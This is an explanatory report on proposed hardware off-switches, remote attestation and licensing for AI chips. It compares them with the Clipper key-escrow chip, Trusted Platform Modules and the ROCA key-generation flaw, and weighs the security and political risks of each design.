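# Hardware kill switches and remote shutdown for AI chips: precedents and the security risks of the supervising hardware

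## How a chip can be checked or disabled from afar

An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models, and a large data centre holds thousands of them. Once a chip leaves the factory, its maker and the government that allowed its sale have little control over where it ends up or what it computes. Some researchers and legislators want chips that let a distant party verify what they are, what software they are running and roughly where they are. Others want a kill switch (or off-switch), which would let someone other than the user stop the chip from working.

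The main argument for controlling AI through hardware is that chips are hard to copy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that data, algorithms and trained models spread easily, whereas chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, and the clusters that train leading models draw enough power for outsiders to detect them. They sketch twelve mechanisms, including remote enforcement through hardware, but disagree among themselves about which, if any, would be desirable.

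The most immediate reason to check chips remotely is smuggling. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. According to *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen for CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, it is "indisputable" that chips are reaching unauthorized countries, including China, though nobody knows how many. The three expect location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but think the shortcomings of such checks have had too little attention. Congress may soon require something similar. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a passage from the March 2026 committee text that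 calls for mechanisms to show whether an exported chip has ended up where it should not be. The passage does not call for a way to turn chips off.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, is concerned with theft as well, because companies often put valuable chips in places with limited oversight. He also considers a more drastic use. If a leading laboratory found that the usual way of building AI produces systems that seek power and can develop bioweapons, governments might want to stop many chips at short notice, including lawfully purchased ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this a "pause button" for AI development.

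Tracing a smuggled chip requires information, while making a stolen chip useless requires a lock that resists a thief with tools and time. A general pause requires a lock that also holds against lawful owners, and perhaps against states. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty proposed controls for feasibility, and classed location checks based on signal timing as near-term engineering and hardware off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

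### Shutdown orders and unplugged servers

Two other ways of shutting down AI systems go by similar names. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the means to throttle or shut down those systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The company itself would carry out any order, and officials would get no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. A data-centre operator can also always cut the power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats unplugging as a step that other parties could confirm with cameras or from the site's power draw.

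Both methods require someone in the building to comply, whereas a switch inside the chip is meant for cases where nobody there will.

### From power-on to a signed report

Nearly all of the proposals rely on digital signatures. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature over a message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches both the message and the signer. The check fails if even one bit of the message changes. In practice, the signer signs a hash of the message, which is a short fingerprint of fixed length. A device that only checks signatures needs only the public key, so a thief who takes it apart won't find a key he can sign with.

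Chip makers already use this, for example in Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip. Nvidia documents little of the process, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from patents, a developer forum and traffic intercepted between the chip and its driver (the software on the host computer that operates the chip).

At the factory, Nvidia gives each chip a different secret, called the Device Identity Key. It burns the key into fuses, which are microscopic links that a current can permanently change. Only one security processor on the chip can read the key.

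Secure boot is a chain of checks that begins when a chip powers on. The first instructions come from read-only memory in the silicon and check the maker's signature on the next program before it runs. That program checks the one after it, and so on. On the H100, a small security processor starts first and checks the firmware (low-level software that runs the chip's own machinery) for the processor that manages the rest of the chip. If someone has altered the firmware, the signature no longer matches and the chip does not run it. The read-only code and the fused secret belong to the root of trust, the small part that must be correct for every later check to be reliable. A mistake there is serious because no update can rewrite read-only memory in chips that customers already have.

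Firmware keeps its valid signature even after someone finds a security hole in it. If version 6 fixes a hole in version 5, an attacker could still reinstall version 5 and use the hole. Rollback protection prevents this with a version counter that can only increase, and fuses suit this counter because burning them is irreversible. *Caliptra*, CHIPS Alliance's open design for a root of trust in data-centre chips, lists such reinstallation among its threats, and its published fuse list reserves 128 bits for the firmware's security version number. Other fuses on the list cancel a maker's signing key, which helps if the key leaks, and a single fuse turns off the version check.

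Secure boot keeps foreign code out, but a person on another continent cannot see that it has done so. For that the chip has to report on itself. During start-up each stage takes a hash of the next program before handing over control, and engineers call this hash a measurement. In Caliptra the measurement then goes into the chip's keys. Leaving out some details, each stage computes

next secret = HMAC(current secret, hash of next program)

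where HMAC is a standard one-way function that mixes a secret with a message. The next program receives the new secret and never sees the old one, and the key that signs its reports comes from the new secret. A chip with different firmware therefore ends up with a different signing key, and the firmware cannot work backwards to the right one. The H100 derives its report-signing key in a similar way, from the fused secret and the firmware's measurements.

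In remote attestation, a distant party called the verifier obtains and checks a signed report of the device's identity and software. On the H100, this works roughly as follows.

1. The verifier collects five certificates, each a signed statement about whose key is whose. They lead from the report-signing key, through the chip's fused identity, to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, since a compromised driver could supply a false one.
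2. It asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
3. It requests the report and sends along a nonce, a number that it uses only once. The chip signs the nonce together with the report. Without it, a cheat could play back an old report from a time when the chip was in good order.
4. It checks the signature, then compares the measurements (the report has room for 64) with reference values that Nvidia supplies for that version of the driver and firmware. Any mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

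Nvidia stands behind almost every step here. It burned in the identity, signed the firmware, runs the revocation server and supplies the reference values.

An attestation report can block use of a chip only if something the user needs depends on a good result. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips release the keys for an encrypted session only after the attestation checks succeed, and the encryption also covers the links between several chips.

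Nvidia built these features to protect a customer's data from whoever runs the machine, not to enforce rules against the machine's owner. Gu and colleagues note that the H100's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package to probe its insides, and CHIPS Alliance excludes them too. A smuggler with a warehouse of chips is the kind of attacker who might try this.

### Commands and dead man's switches

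The obvious way to disable a chip remotely is to send it a signed command. This may work on a stolen phone that the thief leaves connected, but anyone who expects the command can block it by unplugging the network cable or putting the machine in a metal room. Petrie states that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips in unknown places, behind shielding, with no internet connection.

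A chip with a dead man's switch works only while it keeps receiving permission, much as a train driver must hold down a pedal to keep the brakes off. In Petrie's version, the chip produces a nonce (a number meant to be used only once), which the owner passes to the authority. The authority signs a licence for that nonce and returns it. The chip checks the signature and adds to a stored allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance, and the chip stops when it reaches zero. The allowance starts from zero at every power-on, so restarting the machine gains nothing. An old licence can't be reused because it is valid only for the nonce it was signed for. For 128-bit nonces, Petrie puts the chance that a new one matches an earlier licence at about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>, assuming 36 trillion earlier licences.

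None of this requires the chip to have a network connection. The owner could carry nonces and licences back and forth on a storage device, which is why such schemes are called offline licensing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reversal to updates. It proposes a guarantee processor, a tamper-protected processor that sits beside the AI chip and enforces agreed rules. This processor could block the chip if the owner had not installed new firmware for, say, three months.

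If a chip runs until it receives a shutdown command, an attacker can keep it running by cutting its connection. A dead man's switch prevents this by stopping the chip unless its licence is regularly renewed. However, a chip that receives a week-long licence this morning can run until next week, even if the authority decides at noon to stop it. Shorter licences would stop it sooner, but they would also leave less time to repair a broken connection before honest users lose the use of their chips. For this reason, Petrie suggests licences that last for days. An authority could also send shutdown commands to chips that are still online, but a disconnected chip could run until its licence expired.

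### Who holds which key

The parties below recur in every system of this kind, although one organisation often plays several of the parts.

| Party | Keys it may hold | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The firmware-signing key and the keys behind each chip's certificates | Change the software on every chip, and vouch for a chip's identity or revoke it |
| Owner | In some designs, a second firmware-signing key | Approve or refuse updates; control the power, the cables and the building |
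| User | Temporary session keys | Check the chip before sending it data, and encrypt the data |
| Authority | The key that signs licences or "off" commands | Let a chip run, or stop it |
| Attacker | Whatever it can steal | Depends on the key, and on access to the hardware |

A chip's owner and user are often different, since cloud companies buy chips and rent them to customers. Caliptra already requires firmware to be signed with the owner's key as well as the maker's. The authority might be a regulator or a group of states that must sign together.

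The attacker may well be the chip's owner. Petrie designs mainly against a covert group with about a billion dollars. Petrie treats a state as the harder case, because it possesses the chips and may have helped design or manufacture them.

### Three ways to fail

The chip's checking hardware, its firmware, the keys and the servers make up a supervisory layer that controls the device independently of its user. Such a layer can fail in three ways, which also apply to much older systems, such as locks on lost phones and the management processors in office PCs.

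Someone may bypass the licence check so that the chip runs without permission, which engineers call failing open. They may exploit a flaw in the start-up code, tamper with the chip, or steal the licensing authority's private key without access to the chip. Petrie notes that a thief with this key could issue unlimited valid licences, and he suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage.

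The supervising layer can also fail closed, meaning that it blocks people who are entitled to use the chip. A broken connection to the authority can cause this temporarily. Destroying every copy of the licence-signing key would permanently block the use of every chip that depends on it. Keeping backups in several places reduces this risk, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen. Petrie and colleagues also propose an optional response to tampering that blows a large number of fuses and permanently disables the AI chip. This would keep a thief from using the chip, but a false alarm would destroy a working one.

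In the remaining case, the layer works as designed, but whoever controls it uses it for ends that its users never accepted. A government might withhold licences from a rival in a trade dispute, or a corrupt insider might sign firmware that copies customers' data. Ansari regards the main objection to remote disablement as political, because the mechanism creates a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states would find unacceptable.

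The harm a stolen key can do depends on the design. A thief with the key for "off" commands can stop other people's chips. If the stolen key is for licences, the thief can keep chips running, but can stop them only by also destroying the authority's copies of the key or blocking its messages. Where firmware does the checking, the firmware-signing key is the worst to lose, because whoever holds it can replace the firmware that does the checking.

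The usual remedy for misuse is to split the authority's key so that several independent parties must sign together, which prevents any single government from licensing chips on its own. But if all of them must sign, any one can halt everyone's chips by refusing or failing to respond. Ansari lists the unresponsive signatory among the open problems of shared control over training runs. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response, the most destructive part of their design, separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

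## The Clipper chip and government-held keys, 1993–1996

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. The government would keep a copy of each chip's secret key so that police with legal authority for a wiretap could still listen. Two agencies would each hold half of every key. This arrangement was called key escrow, after the practice of leaving a deed or money with a neutral party until certain conditions are met. Clipper failed, and opponents of off-switches for AI chips now cite it as a warning, as Nvidia did in its 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

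The government was reacting to a device AT&T had announced in 1992, a box that sat between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls to anyone with the same box. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and persuaded AT&T to replace its cipher with the new chip. In exchange, the government agreed to buy a large number of boxes. The order was for 9,000 boxes at a total of about $9 million, according to an FBI briefing that the bureau's director sent to the National Security Council (Sessions, 1993).

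The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described the Clipper programme as voluntary. The government's leverage over companies came from export law, which treated encryption products as munitions and required a State Department licence to sell them abroad. Blaze recalls that companies could export products with Clipper inside but could expect no licence for strong encryption that the government couldn't break.

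### How a call worked

When two callers switched on encryption, their boxes agreed on a session key, a secret number used only for that call. Each Clipper chip then used this key to encrypt and decrypt speech with Skipjack, a cipher the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed and kept classified.

Before any speech, each chip also sent the other a block of 128 bits, the Law Enforcement Access Field. Leaving out some details, the chip computed

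access field = Enc(family key; serial number, Enc(unit key; session key), checksum)

where Enc(k; x) means x encrypted with the key k. The unit key was different in every chip, and this was the key that the two agencies kept. The family key was the same in all of them. The serial number took up 32 bits, the encrypted session key 80 and the checksum 16.

A checksum is a short number that a device computes from data to detect changes in it. A Clipper chip would not decrypt anything until it received an access field whose checksum was valid for the current session key, so callers couldn't simply leave the field out.

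*Key Escrowing Today* (1994), by Denning and Smid, gives the official account of what a wiretapper would do next. Denning had reviewed the classified design for the government, and Smid managed the programme.

1. The agency intercepts the call and decrypts the access field with the family key. This gives it the chip's serial number.
2. It sends the serial number to both holders of the keys, the escrow agents, and certifies that it has legal authority for the wiretap. A government attorney has to confirm this.
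3. Officers from both agents carry that chip's key halves on disks to the listening post and load them into a special computer.
4. The computer combines the halves into the unit key, uses the unit key to decrypt the session key, and uses the session key to decrypt the call.

Because both phones used the same session key, an agency with one caller's unit key could decrypt both sides of the call. It could also decrypt any earlier calls from that chip that it had recorded. When its legal authority expired, the agency had to erase the key and confirm to both escrow agents that it had done so.

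The designers split the 80-bit unit key into two parts, each as long as the whole key. One part was random, and the other recorded, bit by bit, whether the first part matched the unit key or differed from it. Anyone with both parts could rebuild the key, but either one alone revealed nothing about it. If the designers had simply cut the key in half, a thief with one half would have had only 40 bits left to guess.

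The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept one half of each key, and a division of the Treasury kept the other. Officers from both had to be present while the chips received their keys in a room built for classified work. Both stored their halves in safes that took two people to open, with copies at a second site. These precautions would have made it hard for one corrupt official to steal keys. They offered less protection against the government as a whole, since NIST and the Treasury both belonged to the executive branch.

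### The flaw in the checksum

In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, Blaze (1994) showed that people could use the encryption without giving the government access. He was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, and the NSA had given him a prototype plug-in card for computers. The card contained Capstone, a more capable relative of Clipper that used the same kind of access field.

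The weakness was in how the receiving chip checked whether an access field was genuine. It lacked the sender's unit key, so it couldn't decrypt the copy of the session key and compare it with the real one. It could only verify the 16-bit checksum, which about one in every 65,536 random blocks would pass. A user with a card could have software try random blocks until one passed. The chip at the other end would accept that block and communicate as usual, while a wiretapper who decrypted it would find meaningless digits in place of the serial number and session key.

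The search took about 42 minutes on average on the prototype card, which was far too long for connecting a phone call but tolerable for email or stored files. Several cards working together would have shortened the search. Blaze built a file-storage program that used this method to evade the access field.

The government played down the result. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out, as the paper itself had, that the flaw did not expose anyone's conversations. It added that government researchers had known a user could defeat the access field with enough time and trouble, and had accepted this. Denning and Smid noted that AT&T's telephone box had no external connection for testing blocks and stopped waiting if a valid one did not arrive quickly. The demonstration therefore applied to the computer card, and telephone calls through Clipper remained open to wiretaps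 in practice.

NIST also observed that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would probably choose something simpler, such as a different encryption device. This was a fair response to Blaze's result, but it also meant that a careful criminal had no reason to use a Clipper phone.

The flaw was hard to repair without creating another. Denning and Smid expected production cards to count faulty access fields and to pause or lock up after too many, which would have stopped users from bypassing the control. Blaze had already considered such limits, including a chip that destroyed itself, and warned that an attacker could then disable someone else's device by putting noise on the line.

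A longer checksum would have avoided this drawback. At the speed of the prototype card, a 32-bit checksum would have raised the average search from 42 minutes to about five years. But the 128-bit block was full, and enlarging it would have required changes to the chips, protocols and applications. Blaze suggested leaving 16 bits of the session key out of the block and using the space for the checksum. The wiretapper would then have to guess the missing bits, which Blaze thought would take a few seconds at most with suitable hardware.

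### Few buyers

AT&T was the only company that made a full product around Clipper. By early 1996 it had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its telephone security devices, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). That total covers four models, only two of which contained Clipper, so it overstates demand for the chip. The model with Clipper alone went mainly to US government customers. *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* adds that the government was the only major customer, and that most of the devices it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years.

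Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened the end, but that Clipper would have failed without it. The store of keys would have become a more attractive target with every chip sold. Clipper also made little economic sense, because software could increasingly encrypt at almost no cost, while a Clipper box cost over $1,000 and its access feature didn't benefit the buyer.

The government next tried to apply escrow to software. Under draft rules from November 1995, which the National Research Council reproduces, companies could more easily export programs with keys of up to 64 bits if the encryption would not work until an approved agent held the key. The council recommended that US policy promote the widespread use of cryptography. Officials kept proposing similar schemes, called "key recovery", until about the end of the decade, when the government relaxed the export rules and gave up. The NSA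 published Skipjack in 1998.

Police had warned that encryption would keep them from getting evidence through wiretaps. Blaze cites the official count for 2010, when investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, but it never kept them from the evidence. He explains that investigators could usually get the unencrypted content, or the keys, from a computer at one end of the communication. The count excludes wiretaps that police never attempted because they expected encryption, so it is weaker evidence than it appears.

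### The case against stored keys

After Clipper, eleven cryptographers and security specialists published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), which generalized the objections to other schemes that give a third party access to keys. Two people who encrypt a call need only their own devices and a key that they can throw away afterwards. If a third party must be able to listen, somebody also has to store keys, decide who may have them and deliver them safely. Each of these tasks can go wrong, and a thief has reason to put much more effort into stealing the keys to millions of devices than into breaking into one.

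Living Internet's *Encryption Key Recovery Systems* quotes the conclusion of the 1998 edition, which called the costs and risks "very substantial" and put the burden of proof on those who wanted key recovery. The 1998 edition also warned that expensive or cumbersome requirements could delay the spread of encryption on increasingly vulnerable networks. Several of the same specialists argued similarly about complexity and valuable targets in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), when governments were again seeking access to encrypted data.

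Before Clipper was public, an FBI briefing that Sessions sent in February 1993 acknowledged that the list of chip keys gave access to every Clipper device. Police would have been unable to listen if the government lost the list, and anyone who stole it could have listened too. A theft would also have been hard to repair, because a chip's unit key could not be changed during the life of the chip. According to *The GCHQ Protocol and its Problems*, a later British key escrow scheme also had "serious problems" with replacing compromised keys.

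The National Research Council pointed out in Clipper's favour that most communications at the time were unencrypted. A Clipper call was more private than an ordinary phone call but less private than one encrypted by a device without an access feature, because anyone who got past Clipper's safeguards could use the access built into it. Too few Clipper devices were sold for anyone to learn how well those safeguards would have worked. When Denning and Smid wrote, the escrow agents had not yet released any keys for a wiretap.

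### Does the comparison fit an off-switch?

The government needed a copy of every Clipper chip's key so that it could decrypt calls. A thief who obtained these unit keys and the family key could have decrypted calls recorded years before. A dead man's switch of the kind Petrie proposes needs no such store of keys, because the chips hold only a public key. Somebody who stole the authority's licence-signing key could not use it to read anyone's data, and could only affect what chips can do from then on.

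A signing key would also be a valuable target. One signing key is easier to guard than millions of unit keys, but a thief who stole it could defeat the control on every chip that accepts its signatures. If designers hard-wire the matching public key into the silicon, the authority can't replace it in chips already sold, just as Clipper's agents couldn't replace a unit key.

The flaw Blaze found is better evidence about enforcement than about danger to users, because it helped users and harmed only the wiretappers. The government relied on a chip to act against its owner's wishes, and the owner could experiment on it in private for as long as he liked. The owner of an AI chip would be in the same position. He could not feasibly guess a modern digital signature, as one could a 16-bit checksum, so he would look for a weakness elsewhere. The lock-out problem also arises in the optional tamper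 response that Petrie and colleagues propose.

The need for secrecy is a weaker parallel between Clipper and an off-switch for AI chips. Clipper depended on a classified design. Denning and Smid feared that anyone who knew the cipher, the family key and the method for making access fields could build compatible devices without escrow. The government let a few outside experts examine the cipher, Skipjack, and they found no significant risk in it, but the flaw that Blaze reported was in the access field. An off-switch that checks signatures does not need a secret design, because knowing the whole design does not enable anyone to sign a licence. A manufacturer might keep the design secret anyway, as Nvidia does with much of the H100's start-up process. Buyers would then have to rely on the manufacturer's account of what the switch can do.

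Buyers of AI chips also have fewer alternatives. People who disliked Clipper could encrypt with cheap software, but no software can replace AI chips. A foreign buyer who objected to an American off-switch would have to find another supplier with good enough chips or do without. Such objections are likely. The National Research Council thought it "highly unlikely" that foreign governments would buy Clipper devices for secure communications, because Washington had openly announced the access feature. An off-switch would make their data centres dependent on Washington's permission to operate, although it would not let Washington read their data.

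## Trusted Platform Modules and remote attestation

In 1999 Intel, Microsoft, IBM and other companies formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance to design a chip that would protect a PC's cryptographic keys and prove to a remote party what software the PC was running. The chip, called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), had a different purpose from Clipper, which would have let the government listen to a device's owner. Most PCs now have a TPM, either as a separate chip or as a function of the main processor.

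By 2002, IBM was selling a forerunner of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in its desktops and ThinkPad laptops. *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford, 2002) describes it as essentially a smart-card chip placed on the motherboard. Safford, an IBM researcher giving his own views, thought its main benefit was storing private keys cheaply where a virus couldn't copy them. The Trusted Computing Group, successor to the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), adopted the alliance's specifications in April 2003.

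Microsoft had a more ambitious project called Palladium. Its manager, John Manferdelli, said in an interview published in July 2002 that the idea began about four years earlier, when a few employees were looking for ways to protect online films (Microsoft, 2002). Palladium would combine a security chip with changes to the processor, keyboard and display. Protected programs could then run beside ordinary Windows, in memory that even Windows could not read. Microsoft renamed the project the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base in January 2003 and planned to build it into a future version of Windows.

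### Measured boot

A TPM has a set of small memory slots called Platform Configuration Registers. Software cannot simply write a value into the registers that record start-up. It can only send the TPM a program's measurement, or hash, and the TPM then applies this rule:

new value = hash(old value, measurement)

A PC uses the rule at start-up as follows.

1. The register starts at zero. A small piece of the PC's built-in firmware runs first. Nothing has checked this code, so it belongs to the root of trust.
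2. That code hashes the rest of the firmware, sends the hash to the TPM and only then runs the firmware.
3. The firmware does the same with the boot loader, the program that loads the operating system.
4. The boot loader does the same with the kernel, the core of the operating system.

Each program's hash goes into the register before the program runs. A malicious boot loader can add more hashes, but it cannot remove its own.

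An example with small numbers shows why changing one program changes the final value. Suppose the rule multiplies the old value by 31, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits, instead of using a real hash. The firmware, boot loader and kernel have measurements of 412, 275 and 630. An attacker then alters the boot loader, which changes its measurement to 276.

| Step | Program | Register with the expected software | Register with the altered boot loader |
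|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firmware | 412 | 412 |
| 2 | Boot loader | 047 | 048 |
| 3 | Kernel | 087 | 118 |

The kernel is identical in both cases, but the last step starts from a different number and so ends at a different one. The altered boot loader could easily defeat this toy rule by reporting 599 for the kernel instead of 630, which would bring the register back to 087. A real TPM uses a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen result.

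A single register can cover any number of programs this way, but its final value doesn't show which of them changed, so the PC also keeps a log of each measurement. Anyone with the log can repeat the calculation, and if someone has edited the log, the result won't match the register.

Unlike secure boot, measured boot does not block anything. A PC with measured boot alone will start an altered kernel and record that it did so. Safford stressed this because critics had written that the TPM would control start-up. The TPM responds to requests and cannot control what the processor runs.

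One use of this record is sealing, in which the TPM encrypts a secret and decrypts it only while chosen registers hold the same values as before. If a virus has altered the operating system, the values differ and the secret stays encrypted.

### The quote and the verifier's decision

The other use is remote attestation, which works much as it does on the H100. The TPM signs the verifier's nonce together with the register values, producing a signed statement called a quote. The PC sends the verifier the quote, the log and a certificate for the signing key. The verifier checks all three, recalculating the register values from the log.

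If everything matches, the verifier learns which programs the PC loaded but not whether they are trustworthy, because a hash only distinguishes one program from another. To judge that, the verifier needs its own list of acceptable measurements and a policy for programs not on it. A bank could use such a list to reject a PC with a known virus, or just as easily one with a browser the bank does not approve of.

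The certificate was the hardest part to organise. Each TPM has a unique endorsement key, and someone, usually the manufacturer, has to record the public half to vouch for the chip later. If a PC showed this key to every website, they could all recognise it. The designers therefore proposed that an intermediary chosen by the user would check the endorsement key and then certify a new key for use with other parties. In 2002 none of this was working on IBM's machines. Safford wrote that IBM had never recorded any endorsement keys because no customer had asked it to. Owners could seal their files, but they could not prove to anyone else that a genuine chip had signed a quote.

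### Anderson's warning

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, worried more about who would write the lists than about the chip. In *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), he expected protected programs to take their rules from online servers run by software companies. The owner could not alter a program to ignore those rules, because an altered program would fail attestation and not receive the keys to the files.

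He thought this would lead to remote censorship. If a court found a document defamatory and its writer refused to delete it, the court could order the maker of the word processor to delete it. A dictator's secret police could delete everything a dissident had ever written on the system. He expected the first orders to concern material that few people would defend, such as child pornography, and the rest to follow once judges and police understood what was possible.

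Anderson also described a commercial form of control, in which a law firm that received protected documents from a thousand clients would need permission from each of them to move the files to a rival word processor. Owners could switch the TPM off, but they would lose access to whatever it protected. He suggested that by 2008, losing that access might be intolerable.

For his most extreme example, Anderson imagined an American president in 2010 with two red buttons, one to launch missiles at China and one to turn off every PC there, and asked which the Chinese would fear more. He conceded that this might be an exaggeration, but "only a slight one".

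Safford, answering an earlier version of the FAQ, called much of it speculation presented as fact. The specification contained no list of approved hardware, no list of banned serial numbers and no scheme for certifying software. In the 2003 version, Anderson describes the chip as a passive monitor but still expects Microsoft's software to check hardware and serial numbers. In its own technical FAQ, Microsoft (2003) denied that its system would include any way to delete or disable files, and said that only a machine's owner would decide what ran on it.

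Microsoft also acknowledged that somebody could write a program that would not run without a signed licence, but stressed that the program itself would enforce this policy and could not affect other programs. This answers the charge that the chip would police the PC. It does much less to answer Anderson, whose examples mostly involved applications and the companies that set their rules. The chip would not delete anything itself, but it would make an application that followed those rules hard to replace with one that didn't.

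Safford had a better argument against the fear that the chip would be used for copy protection. The alliance had designed it to protect owners from outside attack, not to withstand an owner with laboratory tools. A company that wanted to control what customers did with films would need much stronger hardware.

### Owner override

Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, took a more moderate position. In *Trusted Computing*, Schoen (2003) rejected claims that the new PCs would refuse to run unapproved software or could not run Linux. He liked most of Microsoft's proposed features, including sealed storage, but objected to remote attestation because it treated an owner's deliberate change the same as one made by a virus.

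At the time, customers of banks that "required" Internet Explorer could set another browser to identify itself as Internet Explorer. Nobody at the bank could tell, and Schoen considered this uncertainty good for competition. Attestation would let customers withhold information about their software but not falsify it. Defenders called attestation voluntary because customers could refuse. Schoen replied that people who need a service are under great pressure to comply.

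Schoen proposed a feature called owner override. Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* had reported an early form of it in October 2002. An owner physically at the machine could tell the TPM to sign a quote containing register values the owner chose. A virus could not do this, so a bank could still detect software that had changed without the owner's knowledge. A company that owned its employees' PCs could still check them, since the employees would not have the owner's credentials. Schoen wrote in his magazine column *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the Trusted Computing Group's members had so far resisted the idea.

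Schoen admitted that the override would rule out some useful applications. Game companies could not use attestation to catch cheaters, because a cheater could order a false report. People also could not send work to a stranger's computer and rely on a quote to show that the stranger had run it honestly. He accepted these losses because PCs could not do these things anyway.

*EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), an unsigned blog post, compared the override to fixing digital certificates by letting anyone forge them, and argued that it would be simpler to leave attestation out. It also argued that Schoen had blamed the wrong feature for locking customers in, since sealed storage could stop a rival program from opening a file even if attestation were removed. Schoen had acknowledged that sealing could make lock-in worse, but wanted to keep it for its security benefits.

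Bechtold (2003), in *Owner Override*, agreed that companies could use sealed storage to lock customers in, and proposed a legal remedy under which services could demand truthful quotes but could reject a PC only for security reasons. Microsoft's antitrust settlement already had a somewhat similar rule, which let Microsoft withhold certain technical information for security reasons but not merely to block competitors. Bechtold recognized that a company could disguise an anticompetitive reason as a security one, and he remained undecided between the two remedies.

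Owner override would defeat a control aimed at the owner, because a smuggler could choose what an AI chip reported to investigators. Bechtold's approach could still work because it restricts the verifier without changing the report. For example, a law might let an authority withhold licences from stolen chips but not from a country over a trade dispute. But the authority could offer a pretext, as Bechtold feared companies would, and a foreign owner would have even less chance of challenging it in court.

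### What PC owners got

Microsoft never released Palladium as it had described it, but one part, the disk-encryption feature BitLocker, first reached customers in Windows Vista. BitLocker usually has the TPM seal the disk's key to the measurements of the start-up software, so a thief who removes the disk or starts the laptop with other software does not get the key. This control benefits the owner, who can keep a recovery password in case the measurements change for an innocent reason, such as a firmware update.

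Windows 11, released in 2021, officially requires a TPM 2.0 chip. This put pressure on owners, since many working PCs lacked a suitable TPM and Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025. But Windows 11 does not require remote attestation, so no outside party has to approve a quote from the TPM each time the system starts.

Employers use attestation to check their own computers. *Microsoft issues advisory for Surface Pro 3 TPM bypass vulnerability*, a news item that a forum member reposted, describes a Microsoft service that examines a PC's registers and logs and reports to the employer's management software whether protections such as secure boot and BitLocker are on. In 2021 Google researchers found that an attacker with physical access to a Surface Pro 3, or with its owner's credentials, could bypass these checks and bring a malicious device into a company's network.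 Schoen had no objection to employers using attestation this way, because they own the machines.

Online games come closer to what he opposed. Riot Games requires players of its shooter *Valorant* on Windows 11 to turn on TPM 2.0 and secure boot, because some cheating software loads before Windows does. The company is treating the PC's owner as the possible attacker. Many players presumably welcome the requirement because they dislike cheating, and those who refuse lose access to the game but can still use their computer.

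Anderson's broader predictions did not come true. By 2008 people could still turn the chip off without great hardship, and nobody had acquired a button that could stop a country's PCs. The unsigned blog post more accurately predicted that attestation would be one of the last features to arrive, because it required an enormous system of certificates. Public opposition may have discouraged companies from trying, so this history doesn't show that the fears were baseless. It is also a weak guide to AI chips, because a single supplier could run the certificates and a government could require their use.

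### A flaw in a billion chips

The most serious failure of the TPM era resulted from an unintentional mistake. Schoen had warned that owners could not tell whether a security chip followed its published specification. He was thinking mostly of secret back doors, but unintentional mistakes were just as hard for buyers to find.

In October 2017 researchers disclosed a flaw in software that the German company Infineon supplied with its security chips. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) named it the "Return of Coppersmith's Attack", after the mathematical method used in the attack. The software generated keys for RSA, a widely used system for encryption and signatures. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds those primes can compute the private key. Finding them is infeasible if they are random enough, but Infineon's software chose primes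 with a particular structure, which left far fewer possibilities to search.

An attacker needed only the public key and a great deal of computing power, not access to the device. Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017) reported an estimate by the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange that fast graphics cards might cut the average energy cost of breaking a 2048-bit key to about $2,000. An attacker would choose targets carefully at that price, but many keys protect things worth more.

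The flaw was in chips made as early as 2012, according to *Public disclosure*, an announcement by CRoCS, the Czech research centre that helped to find it. *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), a review by Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), reports that at least a billion chips had the flaw. The affected chips included TPMs in Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu computers, and chips in identity documents from countries such as Slovakia and Malaysia. The security company Qualys noted that affected devices had passed two of the main certification schemes for such hardware.

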